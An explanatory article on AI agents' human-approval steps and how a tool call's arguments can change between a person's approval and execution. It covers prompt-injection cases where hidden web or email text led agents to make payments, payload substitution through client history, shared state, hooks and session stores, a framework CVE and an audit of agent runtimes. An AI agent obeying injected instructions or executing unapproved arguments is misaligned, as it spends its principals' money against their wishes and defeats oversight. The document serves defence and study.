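# When an AI agent's action changes between a person's approval and its execution

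## What happens between an agent's proposal and its execution?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works towards a goal by using tools, for example to search files, send email, run commands or move money. After each action, it uses the result to choose the next step. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so many agents pause before a consequential one, show a person what they are about to do, and go ahead only if the person approves. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, cite a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval at runtime. The pause protects the person only if the action that runs is the one they approved. This is not guaranteed, because approval and execution are separate events, often handled by separate pieces of code, with time in between.

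### Tool calls and their arguments

A language model on its own produces only output such as text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for the values it accepts. When the model selects one, its output contains a tool call, a structured request to run a named function. The values inside the call are its arguments, and they specify what the function acts on. In the format that OpenAI's *Function calling* describes, a request to pay a supplier might look like this:

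```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_51",
  "name": "transfer",
  "arguments": "{\"amount\": 20, \"recipient\": \"vendor-17\"}"
}
```

The arguments arrive as a JSON string, which the application parses before use. The call ID lets the application match each result to its request. No money has moved yet. OpenAI tells developers that their own code must execute the function and return the result to the model, which then writes an answer or makes further calls. That trusted code is the executor, as distinct from the model that proposes the call.

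A function call's arguments contain nearly everything that matters to the person whose money is at stake. The same `transfer` function can pay a small invoice or empty an account, and approving only the function's name would cover both.

### Why a model may propose a harmful call

A wrong amount may simply be a mistake by the model. It may also result from prompt injection, which is text written into material the agent reads to make the model follow someone other than its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the CV for interview, and the model may treat that text as an instruction.

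SQL injection in databases looks similar, but engineers can prevent it by making the database keep commands and data apart. David C argues that language models have no such boundary. A model predicts the next token, a small unit of text, from all the text before it, including both the developer's instructions and the stranger's CV. He doubts that anyone will ever fully remove the problem, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges. He advises developers whose model can call tools to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

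Attackers have already tried to trick AI agents into making payments. In July 2026, the security company Zscaler described malicious websites with hidden instructions for AI agents. One posed as documentation for a programming library and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). Zscaler tested its own agent on the site in a sandbox with 26 different models, and four of them made the payment. The damage outside the sandbox is less clear, because SC Media reported that the attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested. Attackers also use email. In October, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* on phishing messages designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human readers.

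Most of the models in Zscaler's test did not pay, but an owner who gives an agent a payment tool should not rely only on the model to resist a malicious page. For this reason, David C recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. Human approval can be part of such a safeguard if ordinary code enforces the decision.

### The approval sequence

Suppose the agent has read an invoice and the model has proposed the transfer of 20 shown above. The Python edition of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's library for building agents, describes what happens next.

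The runtime, the code that runs the agent step by step, first checks whether a proposed tool call needs approval. The rule can depend on the call's arguments. In an example from *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools*, part of the documentation for Google's agent framework, Agent Development Kit, a reimbursement needs confirmation only if it exceeds 1,000. If the call needs approval and nobody has decided on it yet, the runtime pauses the run without executing the call and returns the tool's name and arguments to the application.

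The application then shows an approval card, the screen or dialog on which a person reads the proposed action and decides whether to allow it. Its design is largely up to the developer. OpenAI's sample program prints one line with the tool's name and arguments and waits for a yes or no. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, prescribes no particular interface, but it recommends that applications show a tool's inputs to the user before making the call and that a human always be able to refuse. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, which covers agents on that company's platform, likewise advises developers to show all the arguments, but a card that looks complete can still mislead the person reading it.

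If the person rejects the call, the model receives the refusal and can try something else. If the person approves, the application adds the decision to the saved state of the run and tells the runtime to resume. The executor then runs the transfer, and the result goes back to the model. In OpenAI's library, an ordinary approval covers one call, identified by its call ID, but the person can also choose a standing approval, which covers later actions without asking again. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most of the 15 systems it examined request approval for single commands or calls.

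The steps between proposal and execution can take a long time. Cloudflare lists typical waits ranging from minutes, when a tool's server needs an answer in the middle of a request, to months or years, for an approval inside a long business process. Its sample expense workflow gives the approver seven days. Another example sends a reminder after four hours and escalates after 24.

Keeping a program running through a long wait for approval would be wasteful, so the runtime can save the paused run to a file or database and load it when the person answers. The process that loads it may not be the one that paused. The JavaScript edition of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* notes that the server need not stay up in the meantime. It advises developers who expect long waits to store a version number with the saved state, since the agent's code may have changed before anyone replies.

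In Google's framework, the approver's answer may also arrive separately, through email or a chat application, with an identifier that links it to the question. In Cloudflare's Code Mode, the model writes a short program that calls several tools, and approval restarts the program. The runtime replays the results of earlier calls from a log until it reaches the approved call, which it then executes.

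Resuming a run is therefore more like rebuilding it than continuing it. By the time a payment is made, the person has read one copy of the arguments, a database may have stored another, and the executor has received its own. These copies usually match, but pausing the run and adding an approval button does not by itself ensure that they do.

### The time-of-check to time-of-use gap

Programmers knew about this problem long before AI agents existed. The time-of-check to time-of-use gap is the interval between checking something and using it, during which it can change. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, illustrates the gap with a program that runs with administrator rights and edits files for ordinary users. The program checks that the user has permission to write to a file, then opens it.

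Both steps refer to the file by name. If the name points to a different file by the second step, the program uses its administrator rights to open a file whose permissions it never checked. Each step works as intended, but nothing ensures that the file the program opens is the one it checked. MITRE notes that shortening the interval between the steps makes an attack harder without fixing the problem. It is sounder to lock the file before the check, so that it stays the same until the program has used it.

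When a person approves an agent's action, their reading of the proposal is the check and the executor's run is the use. A program may go from check to use in a fraction of a second, but an approval request can go unanswered over a weekend. Developers can do little to shorten the wait, because people need time to read and may be asleep when the request arrives.

The gap also appears in agents with no approver. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examines pairs of tool calls in which the first checks some outside state and the second acts on it. An agent might check that a user has permission and then delete that user's folder, but the permission could lapse between the two calls. The paper suggests rewording such a request so that the folder is deleted only if the user has permission at the moment of deletion. Human approval adds a further difficulty because the proposed action itself may change, as well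 as the world around it.

### Where a transfer of 20 can become 2,000

In the payment example, the card shows a transfer of 20 to vendor-17, a supplier the company has paid many times, and the person approves it. The bank statement later shows that 2,000 went to account-94, which nobody in the company recognises, but the log contains a genuine approval.

An approval means what the person thinks it means only if the card, the stored call, the executed call and the result all agree. The stored copy of the proposed call, with the decision made on it, is the approval record. The last item is the effect, which is what the call changes in the world as distinct from the text of the call. Between these four there are three places where a mismatch can enter:

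| Mismatch | Card | Approval record | Executed call | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 to vendor-17 | 20 to vendor-17 | 20 to vendor-17 | The vendor receives 20 |
| Shown and stored | 20 to vendor-17 | 2,000 to account-94 | 2,000 to account-94 | A stranger receives 2,000 |
| Stored and executed | 20 to vendor-17 | 20 to vendor-17 | 2,000 to account-94 | A stranger receives 2,000 |
| Executed and resulting effect | 20 to vendor-17 | 20 to vendor-17 | 20 to vendor-17 | A stranger receives 20 |

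When the card and the record disagree, the executor can follow the record exactly and still pay the wrong party. The fault is in how the card came to differ from the record. When the record and the executed call disagree, the person saw the correct call and the system stored it, but the executor took its arguments from another source. Executing from the stored record instead of fresh model output addresses this case. In the last row, every copy of the call is identical, but the company's payee list has changed since the approval, so vendor-17 now refers to a different bank account.

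Kodathala and colleagues divide the process a little differently, locating failures in what the human sees, what the human's device signs, and what the system executes afterwards. Their list suits a design in which the approver's phone signs each approval, but many agents don't work that way. The list also ends at execution. The effect needs its own category, because an unchanged call can have a different effect if a payee list or file it uses has changed.

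Payment law has a similar rule for human customers. As Kodathala and colleagues explain, European standards for remote payments require the authentication code to depend on the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either makes the code invalid. The corresponding property for agents is binding, meaning that an approval can release only the action it was given for. Agents need a wider version of the rule because many of their actions involve more than an amount and a payee. An email has recipients, a subject, a body and perhaps attachments, and a shell command may depend on the directory in which it runs.

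### Who is trusted

Whether a safeguard works depends on whom it has to withstand. Here we trust the executor and the approver. We assume that the executor runs the call it receives and that the model cannot rewrite the executor's code. We also assume that the approver is honest and pays ordinary attention.

The model and everything it reads are untrusted, even if the model isn't malicious. A model can produce the same wrong call by misreading an invoice or by following a stranger's hidden instruction, and the safeguard should work in either case. The model's own description of an action is untrusted for the same reason.

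The user who asked for the action may be untrusted too. Agno, a framework for building agents, separates actions that need no approval, those that the requesting user may confirm, and those that need a designated approver. Its example of the last is a $10,000 refund, which a user may request but should not approve. That user may also be running the application that resumes the paused run. If the system trusts whatever that application sends, the user can influence a decision that only the designated approver should make.

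Kodathala and colleagues make a harsher assumption, treating the agent's runtime and the machine it runs on as untrusted along with the model. They place the executor on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach. Many developers have no such separation. In the frameworks that the paper describes as in-process, the approval code runs inside the agent's own process, so anyone who gained control of that process could also operate the approval step. Developers then have to arrange a trusted executor themselves, by keeping its code, credentials and stored approvals out of the model's reach.

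## How can the arguments that run differ from those a person approved?

After a person approves a transfer of 20 to vendor-17, the executor may take the amount and recipient from a new model output, a client message, the run's shared state or a saved session, and other code may edit them on the way. An attack or an accident at any of these points can replace the approved arguments with different ones before execution, which is called payload substitution.

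The approver can also change the arguments. The documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit includes a time-off tool that lets a manager grant fewer days than the employee requested, and the tool then uses the smaller number. According to Pydantic's *Deferred Tools*, an application built with Pydantic AI, a Python framework for agents, can attach replacement arguments to an approval. In both cases the approver has chosen the new values, so the tool should run with those. But a runtime that accepts edits has to verify who sent them, because an approval with altered arguments looks the same whoever altered them.

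### The model writes the call again

Some applications record only that the person approved, then ask the model to continue. The model proposes the transfer again, and the executor runs this second proposal, which nobody has read.

The new call may differ even if the model receives exactly the same input, because a language model usually samples each token from several likely ones. Kodathala and colleagues measured this kind of variation on a simpler task, asking 15 models to approve or refuse the same requests three times each at a setting that allows some randomness. Every model gave the same answer all three times on at least 91% of the requests, but some answers changed. The arguments of an email or a shell command can vary in many more ways than a yes-or-no answer.

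Prompt injection makes a second call even riskier. The agent may have read something new during the wait. Even if it hasn't, the model may now follow a hidden instruction that it ignored the first time.

A developer can accidentally cause a second model call. LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, represents an agent as a graph of steps called nodes, and a node can pause to ask a person a question. LangChain explains that when the answer arrives, the runtime restarts the whole node from its beginning instead of continuing from the line where it paused. If the code before the pause includes the model call, the model writes a new proposal. When the program reaches the question again, it applies the saved answer to the new proposal without asking the person again.

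A user of LangChain's forum raised this problem in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*. The user's team had nodes whose work was supposed to run once, so that a human could verify it. To guarantee a single run, the team would have had to split each node in two, doing the work in the first and asking the human in the second, which the user called "ceremony forced by the runtime". LangChain advises developers to put actions with outside consequences after the pause or in separate nodes. Moving the model call to an earlier node helps similarly, because resuming the later node doesn't repeat the call.

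The restart can also attach an answer to the wrong question. If a node contains several questions, LangGraph matches saved answers to them strictly by position. Suppose the model first proposes a payment to vendor-17 and then one to another supplier, and the person approves only the first. If the model reverses the order when the node restarts, LangGraph applies the approval to the other supplier's payment. LangChain warns developers to keep the questions in the same order each time the node runs.

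In all these cases, nothing compares the new call with the one the person read. Matching call IDs can partly fill this gap, because a new proposal normally comes with a new ID, and a runtime that ties each approval to an ID will detect that nobody has approved the new call. However, the arguments stored under an ID can still change while the ID stays the same.

### The client sends the history back

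Many web applications keep the conversation in the user's browser and send it to the server with each new message. Vercel's AI SDK, a library for adding AI features to web applications, supports this arrangement. According to the SDK's guide *Tool Approvals*, the server in the standard chat setup keeps no conversation between requests and rebuilds it from the messages the client sends. This history, which the guide calls "client-controlled input", includes the proposed tool call, its arguments and the person's approval.

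Before the server runs the tool, it checks the arguments against the tool's schema and applies the approval policy again. One of the guide's examples is a payment tool that needs a person's approval for amounts above 1,000. Its schema requires a number and a piece of text, so 2,000 to account-94 is as valid as 20 to vendor-17. Under the policy, a payment of 2,000 needs approval, but the history already contains an approval, so the payment passes this check too. A policy that prohibited the payment outright would still stop it, despite the approval.

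Neither check shows that the server asked a person about these arguments. When a schema transforms the input, the library compares two copies of it to make sure that the result still matches the approved value. But both copies come from the history that the client sent, so their agreement shows only that the history is consistent. The library doesn't compare them with the request that the server originally issued. The AI SDK documentation says that, without further protection, a client can bypass the human step, and it describes signed approvals as an option for sensitive tools.

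TanStack, which makes another library for web applications, describes a similar flow. The browser returns the full message history, and the server-side engine rebuilds the paused call from it. This design is convenient for developers because it needs no storage on the server.

Whoever controls the client, usually the user, can most easily change the history. This may matter little if that user is also the approver and the tool can access only their own files. It matters much more if the tool spends the company's money, or if a manager should have approved the action.

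The arguments that run can also differ from those approved when a caller supplies the paused run. In Pydantic's design for approvals outside the agent's process, the first run ends and the caller starts a second one, passing in the original message history and a set of decisions, each labelled with a call ID. A browser can't alter the history if the caller is the company's own server and kept the history itself, but it can if the server forwards what the browser sends.

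Agno's *Continue Agent Run* tells developers to resume a paused call by sending back the complete tool record, including the arguments, and changing only the field that marks it as confirmed. To detect a client that changes anything else, the server has to compare the returned record with its own copy. In Agno's sample program *Confirm an ephemeral AgentOS tool call*, the pause is stored only in the saved run, with no separate approval record, so the saved run would be the only copy to compare with. Agno also has a route for administrator decisions, in which the caller sends no tool records and the server applies the decision it already has.

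### The runtime reads shared state when it resumes

A request to resume may contain no arguments. In LangGraph, the application can send just a thread ID and an answer such as "true". LangChain describes the thread ID as a pointer to the saved state that the runtime should load. The client can't tamper with arguments in this message because it contains none, and the executor reads them from the saved state instead.

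The state holding the pending call may change after the person reads the approval card. LangGraph deliberately allows such changes so that a reviewer can correct the model's draft or fill in missing information before the run continues. Application code that updates the same thread for another reason could also alter the call's arguments. An approval containing only the value "true" doesn't identify which arguments the person approved.

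Kodathala and colleagues found that LangGraph and Agno both execute whatever arguments are in the thread's state when the run resumes. Neither checks that these match the arguments that were there when the run paused, so anyone who can change the thread can change the action while the approval stays in place.

For workflows in which a separate system handles approvals and runs the jobs, LangChain sensibly advises that the application submit any changed request as a new job. The message that resumes the graph should not rewrite the original request. A team could apply the same rule to approvals inside the graph, so that any change to a pending transfer creates a new proposal that needs its own approval.

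### Another hook edits the call after the check

A hook is code that a framework runs automatically at a set point, such as just before every tool call. Developers use hooks to log calls, remove secrets or tidy inputs, and often to ask for approval. *Pre-tool use hook*, part of GitHub's documentation for its Copilot developer kit, describes a single hook that can both approve a call and modify its arguments. Strands Agents' *BeforeToolCallEvent* describes hooks that can rewrite the input, change the tool's name or select a different tool, so checking only the arguments would miss some possible changes.

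When several hooks handle the same call, one that runs after the approval hook can change the arguments the person approved. CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, runs hooks in the order the developer registered them, with global hooks before team-specific ones. Each hook receives the call as the previous one left it. The hook point that CrewAI recommends for approval gates is also where developers modify a tool's inputs. A global hook might therefore prompt a person to approve a transfer of 20, and a team's hook might then change the amount.

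A final hook could compare the call with the approved version, but the developer would have to write it carefully. CrewAI stops the call if a hook raises a HookAborted error, but ignores other errors so that one faulty hook can't crash a run. So if the comparison failed with an ordinary programming error, the transfer would go ahead.

A hook can also change the arguments without any hostile or careless edit. When an approved call resumes in Pydantic AI, the framework validates the model's arguments again and runs the validation hooks a second time. Pydantic warns that a hook that reads the time or an account balance may then produce different arguments from those the person saw. Suppose a hook sets the payment to the full balance the company owes vendor-17. On Friday the card shows 20. By Monday more invoices have arrived, and the hook returns 2,000, although the person approved a payment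 of 20.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a rule for this conflict in its auto mode, where an automated reviewer decides on many calls in place of a person. If a hook rewrites a call, Claude Code can deny the changed version because the reviewer saw only what the model wrote. The model may then propose the changed call itself so that the reviewer can examine it. If the model repeats it exactly in its next response, the hook runs again and can still block the call, but Claude Code discards any further rewrite, so any call that runs is the one the reviewer saw. In some sessions, however, hooks from the settings or a plugin can change shell commands and file edits without triggering this denial.

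Only people who write, install or configure hooks can make these changes, and they are usually on the developer's side. Accidents are therefore more likely here than attacks, although a plugin may bring in hooks that the developer has never read. The comparison has to come after the last hook that can edit the call, because an earlier one would check a version that may not run.

### Someone can write to the session store

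A paused run is stored in a file or a database while it waits for approval. The sample program in OpenAI's guide saves the run to a JSON file and loads it again before asking the person. It writes the question from the copy still in memory, then resumes the run from the copy it loaded. The two copies match in a short demonstration on one computer. If the approval takes days and a different process resumes the run, the stored copy may be the only one left, and someone could alter it after the person has read the question.

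Database administrators may have write access to the store, and so may other services that share its credentials. The agent may have it too, if its tools can write files or run commands on the machine where the store is. In that case, a prompt injection could alter a pending approval without going through the approval interface.

The runtime needs to compare the arguments it loads with a reference that someone with write access to the store can't change. A second copy in the same database would catch an accidental change to one copy, but someone who can write to both could change them together. This is harder than checking what a client sends, because the server can no longer rely on its own saved data being correct.

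### Three missing checks in Google's framework

In July 2026, a public vulnerability record described how the Agent Development Kit had accepted confirmations without checking enough about them. The record, NIST's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), is an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. It says that someone who could alter the session history, or add events to it, could make the framework execute unauthorised tools. Three checks were absent:

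- The framework did not verify that the tool belonged to the agent that was about to run it. An agent set up only to read invoices should not execute a transfer because a confirmation mentions one.
- It did not verify that the tool required confirmation. If a tool never asks for approval, an approval for it should not be in the history, and its presence suggests that something is wrong.
- It did not compare the arguments in the confirmation with those in the original tool call. This is the check that would tell a payment of 20 from one of 2,000.

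Only the third check concerns changed arguments, but the runtime needs the first two to establish that there was a genuine request to compare against. The third check is easy to overlook. The framework's instructions for sending a confirmation from another application cover matching the request's ID and using a fixed name, but they don't mention the arguments of the original call. The Agent Development Kit documentation labels the confirmation feature experimental.

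Google rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, while NIST had not published a score. Google assumed that an attacker could work over a network, without special privileges or any action by a user. That assumption fits an application that lets outsiders influence the session history. If only a trusted service can write to the history, an attacker would first need another way in, so the danger depends on the application.

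Version 2.5.0 of the framework's Python edition contains the fix, according to *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), an entry in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software. The entry lists every earlier version as affected, including those released before version 1.14.0 introduced the confirmation feature.

After the update, Kodathala and colleagues tested version 2.12.0 with five confirmations that did not match the original call, and it resisted all five. But someone who could write to the session store could still substitute the arguments.

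### An audit of ten agent runtimes

That test was part of an audit of ten runtimes that Kodathala and colleagues published in October 2026. They wrote one test program, or probe, for each runtime and ran each probe in its own isolated environment. A stub replaced the language model so that the results would not depend on a live model's output. The audit therefore examined how the runtimes handle a changed call, but did not estimate how often a real model would change one.

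The researchers graded each runtime's binding by who could break it. They considered three parties: the approver, whose edits they accepted as legitimate; anyone able to call the runtime's documented function for resuming a run; and anyone able to write to the store behind it. A runtime passed if neither the resume caller nor the store writer could change what ran. It received a partial mark if only the store writer could, and it failed if the resume caller could.

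The results have twelve rows, because CrewAI and AutoGen, a framework from Microsoft, each have two approval mechanisms. Binding was measurable in eight of them:

| Runtime and version | Binding | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | Pass | It ties each call ID to one set of arguments and rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ |
| AutoGen 0.7.5, code approval | Pass | It executes exactly the code that the person approved |
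| Model Context Protocol Python SDK 2.3.0 | Pass | The arguments stay on the server |
| Google Agent Development Kit 2.12.0 | Partial | It resists mismatched confirmations, but a store writer can substitute arguments |
| LangGraph 1.2.15 | Fail | It executes the arguments in the thread's state at resume time |
| Agno 3.1.3 | Fail | It executes the arguments in the thread's state at resume time |
| Pydantic AI 2.56.0 | Fail | It executes the arguments in the history that the caller supplies |
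| CrewAI 1.15.27, pre-tool hook | Fail, low severity | A later hook can change arguments that an earlier hook approved |

Three passed, one was partial and four failed. The three that passed show that ordinary agent software can provide binding, and in more than one way. A pass covers only binding, not other properties such as the card's accuracy or whether someone could use the same approval twice. CrewAI's failure is less serious than the others because a hook makes the change, not an outside caller.

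The remaining four rows have no measured result for binding. The general human-input features of CrewAI and AutoGen have no approved action to bind, and smolagents 1.26.0 has no built-in approval mechanism. OpenClaw 2026.10.3's main loop needs a live model, so the researchers assessed it only by reading its released code and left that judgement out of the count.

In September 2026, Arun Kumar reported payload substitution in released agent products. Version 3.0.9 was the last Agno release then publicly listed as affected, so Kodathala and colleagues ran their probe on that version, on 3.0.10 and on 3.1.3, the latest release they measured. Substitution through the remote route for continuing a run worked on all three, although 3.1.3 blocked one simple way of using an approval twice. Upgrading from 3.0.9 to either later version would therefore not have fixed the problem.

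These results apply to the approval mechanisms that each runtime documents. An application can add its own protection, for example by resuming runs only from a trusted service, which can keep outsiders away from the resume function. The four failures in eight rows therefore can't be used to estimate the share of deployed agents that are vulnerable. The sample is too small, and the audit did not record how many applications use each runtime or how they configure it. New releases may also change the results.

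The researchers wrote manual test procedures for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, which are widely used proprietary coding agents, but did not run those procedures.

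## Why does running the stored arguments close the gap?

In the four runtimes that failed the audit, something other than the approver's decision could change the arguments after approval. A runtime can prevent this by saving the proposed call before anyone sees it, then executing the saved copy once the person approves. The model can't alter the saved call, so nothing it reads during the wait can change the payment's amount or recipient.

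### The method

The method needs three functions. In this sketch, `change_status` stops the program if the record does not have the status it expects.

```python
def propose(call):
    call = validate_and_fill_defaults(call)
    record_id = records.insert(call.name, call.args, status="pending")
    show_card(records.read(record_id))
    return record_id

def decide(record_id, approver, answer):    # "approved" or "declined"
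    check_may_decide(approver, record_id)
    records.change_status(record_id, "pending", answer)

def execute(record_id):
    records.change_status(record_id, "approved", "used")
    record = records.read(record_id)
    return run_tool(record.name, record.args)
```

Only `propose` accepts the payment's arguments. The other two functions take only an identifier, so a message that approves or resumes the payment has no place for a new amount.

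The runtime validates the arguments before storing them because validation can change the call. Suppose `transfer` has an optional currency argument with a default value. If the runtime fills in the default only at execution, the person never sees the currency, and a later change to the default would change the payment. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tool Approval* describes a stricter arrangement in Inspect, the institute's framework for testing models. For tools it runs itself, Inspect converts the arguments to the types the tool expects, fills in defaults and shows the approver the result as JSON. The tool then runs with the arguments Inspect rebuilds from the approved JSON. If converting a value to JSON and back would change it, as with a password masked in the JSON, Inspect refuses the call.

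The runtime then writes the call to the approval record and draws the card from that record. If the database cut off a long email address, the person would see the shortened version and could refuse it. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system with 85 tools that also saves before asking. When it rates a request as too risky to run automatically, it suspends the request, saves a snapshot of the parameters and then asks for approval.

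The system links the person's decision to the stored record by its ID. In *Tool Approval*, a guide from the database and server platform Convex, the example function for submitting a decision takes the thread ID, the approval ID, a yes or no, and an optional reason. OpenRouter, which offers access to many models, has a library that resumes a paused run using lists of approved and rejected call IDs. The program using the library also passes in the saved state that contains the calls, so the IDs protect the payment only if nobody can alter that state.

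When the person approves, the executor loads the stored arguments and runs the tool with them. The sketch marks the record as used just before the tool runs, so that two simultaneous requests can't both make the payment.

Banks have long had similar advice. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, tells developers in its *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet* to generate and store the important transaction data on the server and to keep the client from changing it. It also recommends a final check, tied to execution, that the user authorised the transaction. OWASP warns that a system accepting new transaction data along with the authorisation may execute a different transfer from the one the user authorised.

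### Why later text cannot reach the arguments

The executor runs the stored call if the person approved it, and otherwise runs nothing.

Text that the agent reads after the write may cause the model to produce any output, but the executor does not take its arguments from that output. To change the payment, an attacker would have to change R or D, which means writing to the store or answering in the approver's place. Developers can control access to a database and an approval page with ordinary software, but they have no comparable way to control how a language model responds to hostile text.

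Running the stored arguments also protects against accidents. If the model generates a different amount on a second attempt, the change does no harm as long as the executor never uses that attempt. Cloudflare's Code Mode avoids a second attempt. It records the pending method and arguments before it pauses, then reuses the same source code after approval.

Text the agent read before the write can still affect R. In that case, the wrong amount is in the record from the start, and the card shows it to the person who decides.

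In *From Approval to Execution*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) require every action that runs under an approval to be one that the approval authorises. They write this as X ⊆ S, where X is the set of actions that run and S is the set of actions authorised. They compare actions by their security meaning, which includes the resource, the operation and the person the action runs for, so two calls with their fields in a different order can count as the same action.

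When a person approves one exact call, S contains only the action they reviewed. Under the rule above, X contains either R or nothing. The requirement therefore holds as long as R is the action the person reviewed and the executor runs nothing else under that approval.

### One payment under two designs

Suppose the agent proposes to pay 20 to vendor-17, but the person who must approve it is in a meeting. While it waits, the agent does other work and opens an email with hidden instructions to pay 2,000 to account-94. The person then approves the original request.

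| Stage | The application asks the model again | The executor runs the stored call |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The model proposes 20 to vendor-17 | The model proposes 20 to vendor-17, and the runtime saves it as record 51 |
| Wait | The agent reads the email | The agent reads the email |
| Approval | The application notes that the person approved | The application attaches the approval to record 51 |
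| Execution | The model writes a call for 2,000 to account-94, and the executor runs it | The executor loads record 51 and runs it |
| Payment | 2,000 to account-94 | 20 to vendor-17 |

The model may follow the hidden instruction in either design. But when the executor runs only stored calls, a proposal to pay 2,000 becomes record 52, with its own card. The attacker then needs a person to approve a payment of 2,000 to an unfamiliar account, because the existing approval covers only the payment of 20.

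### Comparing a resubmitted call with the record

Some systems let the agent or the client send the arguments again, and run them only if they match the approved ones. The OpenAI library that passed the audit works this way. Vercel's library can do something similar without storing the conversation. According to AI SDK's *AI_InvalidToolApprovalSignatureError*, a developer can configure a secret that the server uses to sign each approval request, and the server then rejects an approval if the arguments have changed since signing.

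If the comparison is complete, only the approved call can run under either method. When the call has changed, a system that compares arguments rejects it and no payment happens, whereas a system that ignores resubmitted arguments makes the payment the person approved. Ignoring them lets the work continue, but it may hide an attempted attack. OWASP treats any attempt to modify transaction data after the user has entered it as an attack to be logged and investigated. A system that runs the stored call can still log a mismatch.

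Zhu and colleagues tested both methods in five released software packages. They installed or enabled protections in each, then tried 60 times to run a changed action under an existing approval. None of the changed actions ran. Four packages compared each call with the approved one and rejected all 55 changed calls they received. The fifth, a workflow tool called Lobster, ran a protected snapshot, so the original action ran in all five of its trials. Before the repair, Lobster had run all five changed actions. Unchanged actions still ran in every package with the protections on.

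These trials show that the protections work in real code, but they don't show how many products need them. The researchers chose the packages deliberately, generated the approvals automatically and repeated each change five times to check that the result was stable.

Running the stored call avoids errors that a comparison can make, such as leaving out a field. When Zhu and colleagues protected only an action's target in one package, changed content got through in all five trials. Protecting every argument stopped it.

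A final check can also fail if the call changes after it. The researchers built four controlled designs and tried a final check in each. The check blocked every change when nothing could alter the call between checking and use. When something could, a changed action got through in all four. In a tool for running commands on remote machines, the changed command ran in all five trials when the program reread changeable input after the check. When the program instead ran the copy it had already checked, it executed only the reviewed command.

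A comparison may also reject a call over a harmless difference, such as 20 versus 20.0, unless the system first converts both calls to a canonical form, one fixed way of writing a tool call. If the server already has the stored call, it is simpler to run that copy and use the comparison to flag differences.

### Edits, changed plans and refusals

An approver who wants to pay 12 instead of 20 needs a way to replace the arguments that the agent can't also use. In TanStack's *Tool Approval*, edited arguments replace the whole set, and the server validates them before the tool runs. The approver's message therefore contains every value the tool will use. If the library merged the edit into the saved call, the approver would also be accepting whatever the other fields contained at that moment.

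Inspect also requires an edit to include every argument. It doesn't let an approver replace a transfer with a call to a different function, because that would be a new action, not a correction. Its log keeps both the call the model proposed and the one the approver substituted, so an investigator can tell who chose the final amount.

A developer can handle edits in the store-then-execute method by closing the old record and writing a new one. Suppose a payment needs approval from a manager and an accountant. The manager approves 20, and the accountant changes the amount to 12. The manager's approval stays with the old record, so the manager has to review the new amount. OWASP suggests the same for banks, where a change to the transaction data can reset the authorisation process.

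The agent may also change its plan while it waits for approval, for example if it learns that the company has already paid the invoice. It can't edit the record, but it can propose a different action, which gets a new record. Unless someone withdraws the old request, a person could approve both. Letting the agent withdraw its own pending requests seems reasonable, because a withdrawal can only stop an action that the agent could have chosen not to propose.

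The withdrawal has to update the stored record as well as be reported to the model. If an unrelated generation starts while an approval is pending, Convex sends the model a message that the system denied the request, but it doesn't save the denial, so the request stays pending in storage. A person could then approve a payment that the model treats as denied and may already have replaced.

If the person declines, the record's status changes to "declined" and the executor can't run it. TanStack sends the reviewer's reason back to the model as the result of the failed call. If the reason is that the recipient was wrong, the model may propose a corrected payment, but that payment needs its own record and decision. Even a reviewer who writes "this should go to vendor-18" has not approved a payment to vendor-18.

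TanStack distinguishes declining a request from cancelling it, which abandons the request without an answer. Inspect ends an outside agent's test run after three consecutive responses containing rejected calls, which limits how long the agent can keep asking.

### Conditions for the method to work

Running the stored arguments closes the gap only if the approval card and the executor use the same record. The agent must not be able to write to that record or answer for the approver, and there must be no other way to call the tool.

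To execute from the record the person approved, the system must take every argument from it. If the record contains only "pay the amount in invoice.pdf", someone could change the amount by editing the file without changing the record, so the record has to contain the amount itself. Protecting the first input was enough in two of the four controlled designs that Zhu and colleagues built, but it failed in the other two because a later step read another value that could change. Even if the call stays the same, the circumstances around it can still change.

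*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' tool calls against formal rules and gives the agent no part in deciding whether a call may run. The host program treats each proposed call as untrusted data, and the agent never writes approval records. A hidden note saying that the customer has already approved doesn't satisfy the rules, because the host accepts only a confirmation tied to the exact proposal.

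Asking for approval in the agent's own chat is weaker, because the agent may not know who is answering. Kodathala and colleagues describe a case from a red-team study, a test in which researchers act as attackers. An agent asked for confirmation twice before a destructive reset. Both times, the person who had requested the reset confirmed it, and nothing checked whether that person, who was not the owner, had the authority to do so.

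Other routes to a tool are easy to miss. Course slides from UT Austin give the example of a grading pipeline that calls Canvas, a university course system, directly. The agent's permission rules don't apply to the pipeline's request because it isn't a tool call. Inspect also can't intercept calls that the model's provider makes to remote tool servers while the model is generating its answer, so it raises an error if a developer combines such a server with an approval policy.

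When Inspect works with an agent that runs its own tools, it usually returns the approved call to that agent. According to UK AISI, an approval in the log then means that Inspect permitted the call, not that the call ran. Inspect has more control over tools that run on its own host. By default, these tools run only for a call the model has proposed, once per proposal and with the approved arguments. If a developer turns this requirement off, they run for any call the agent sends.

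### Testing the ASU gateway

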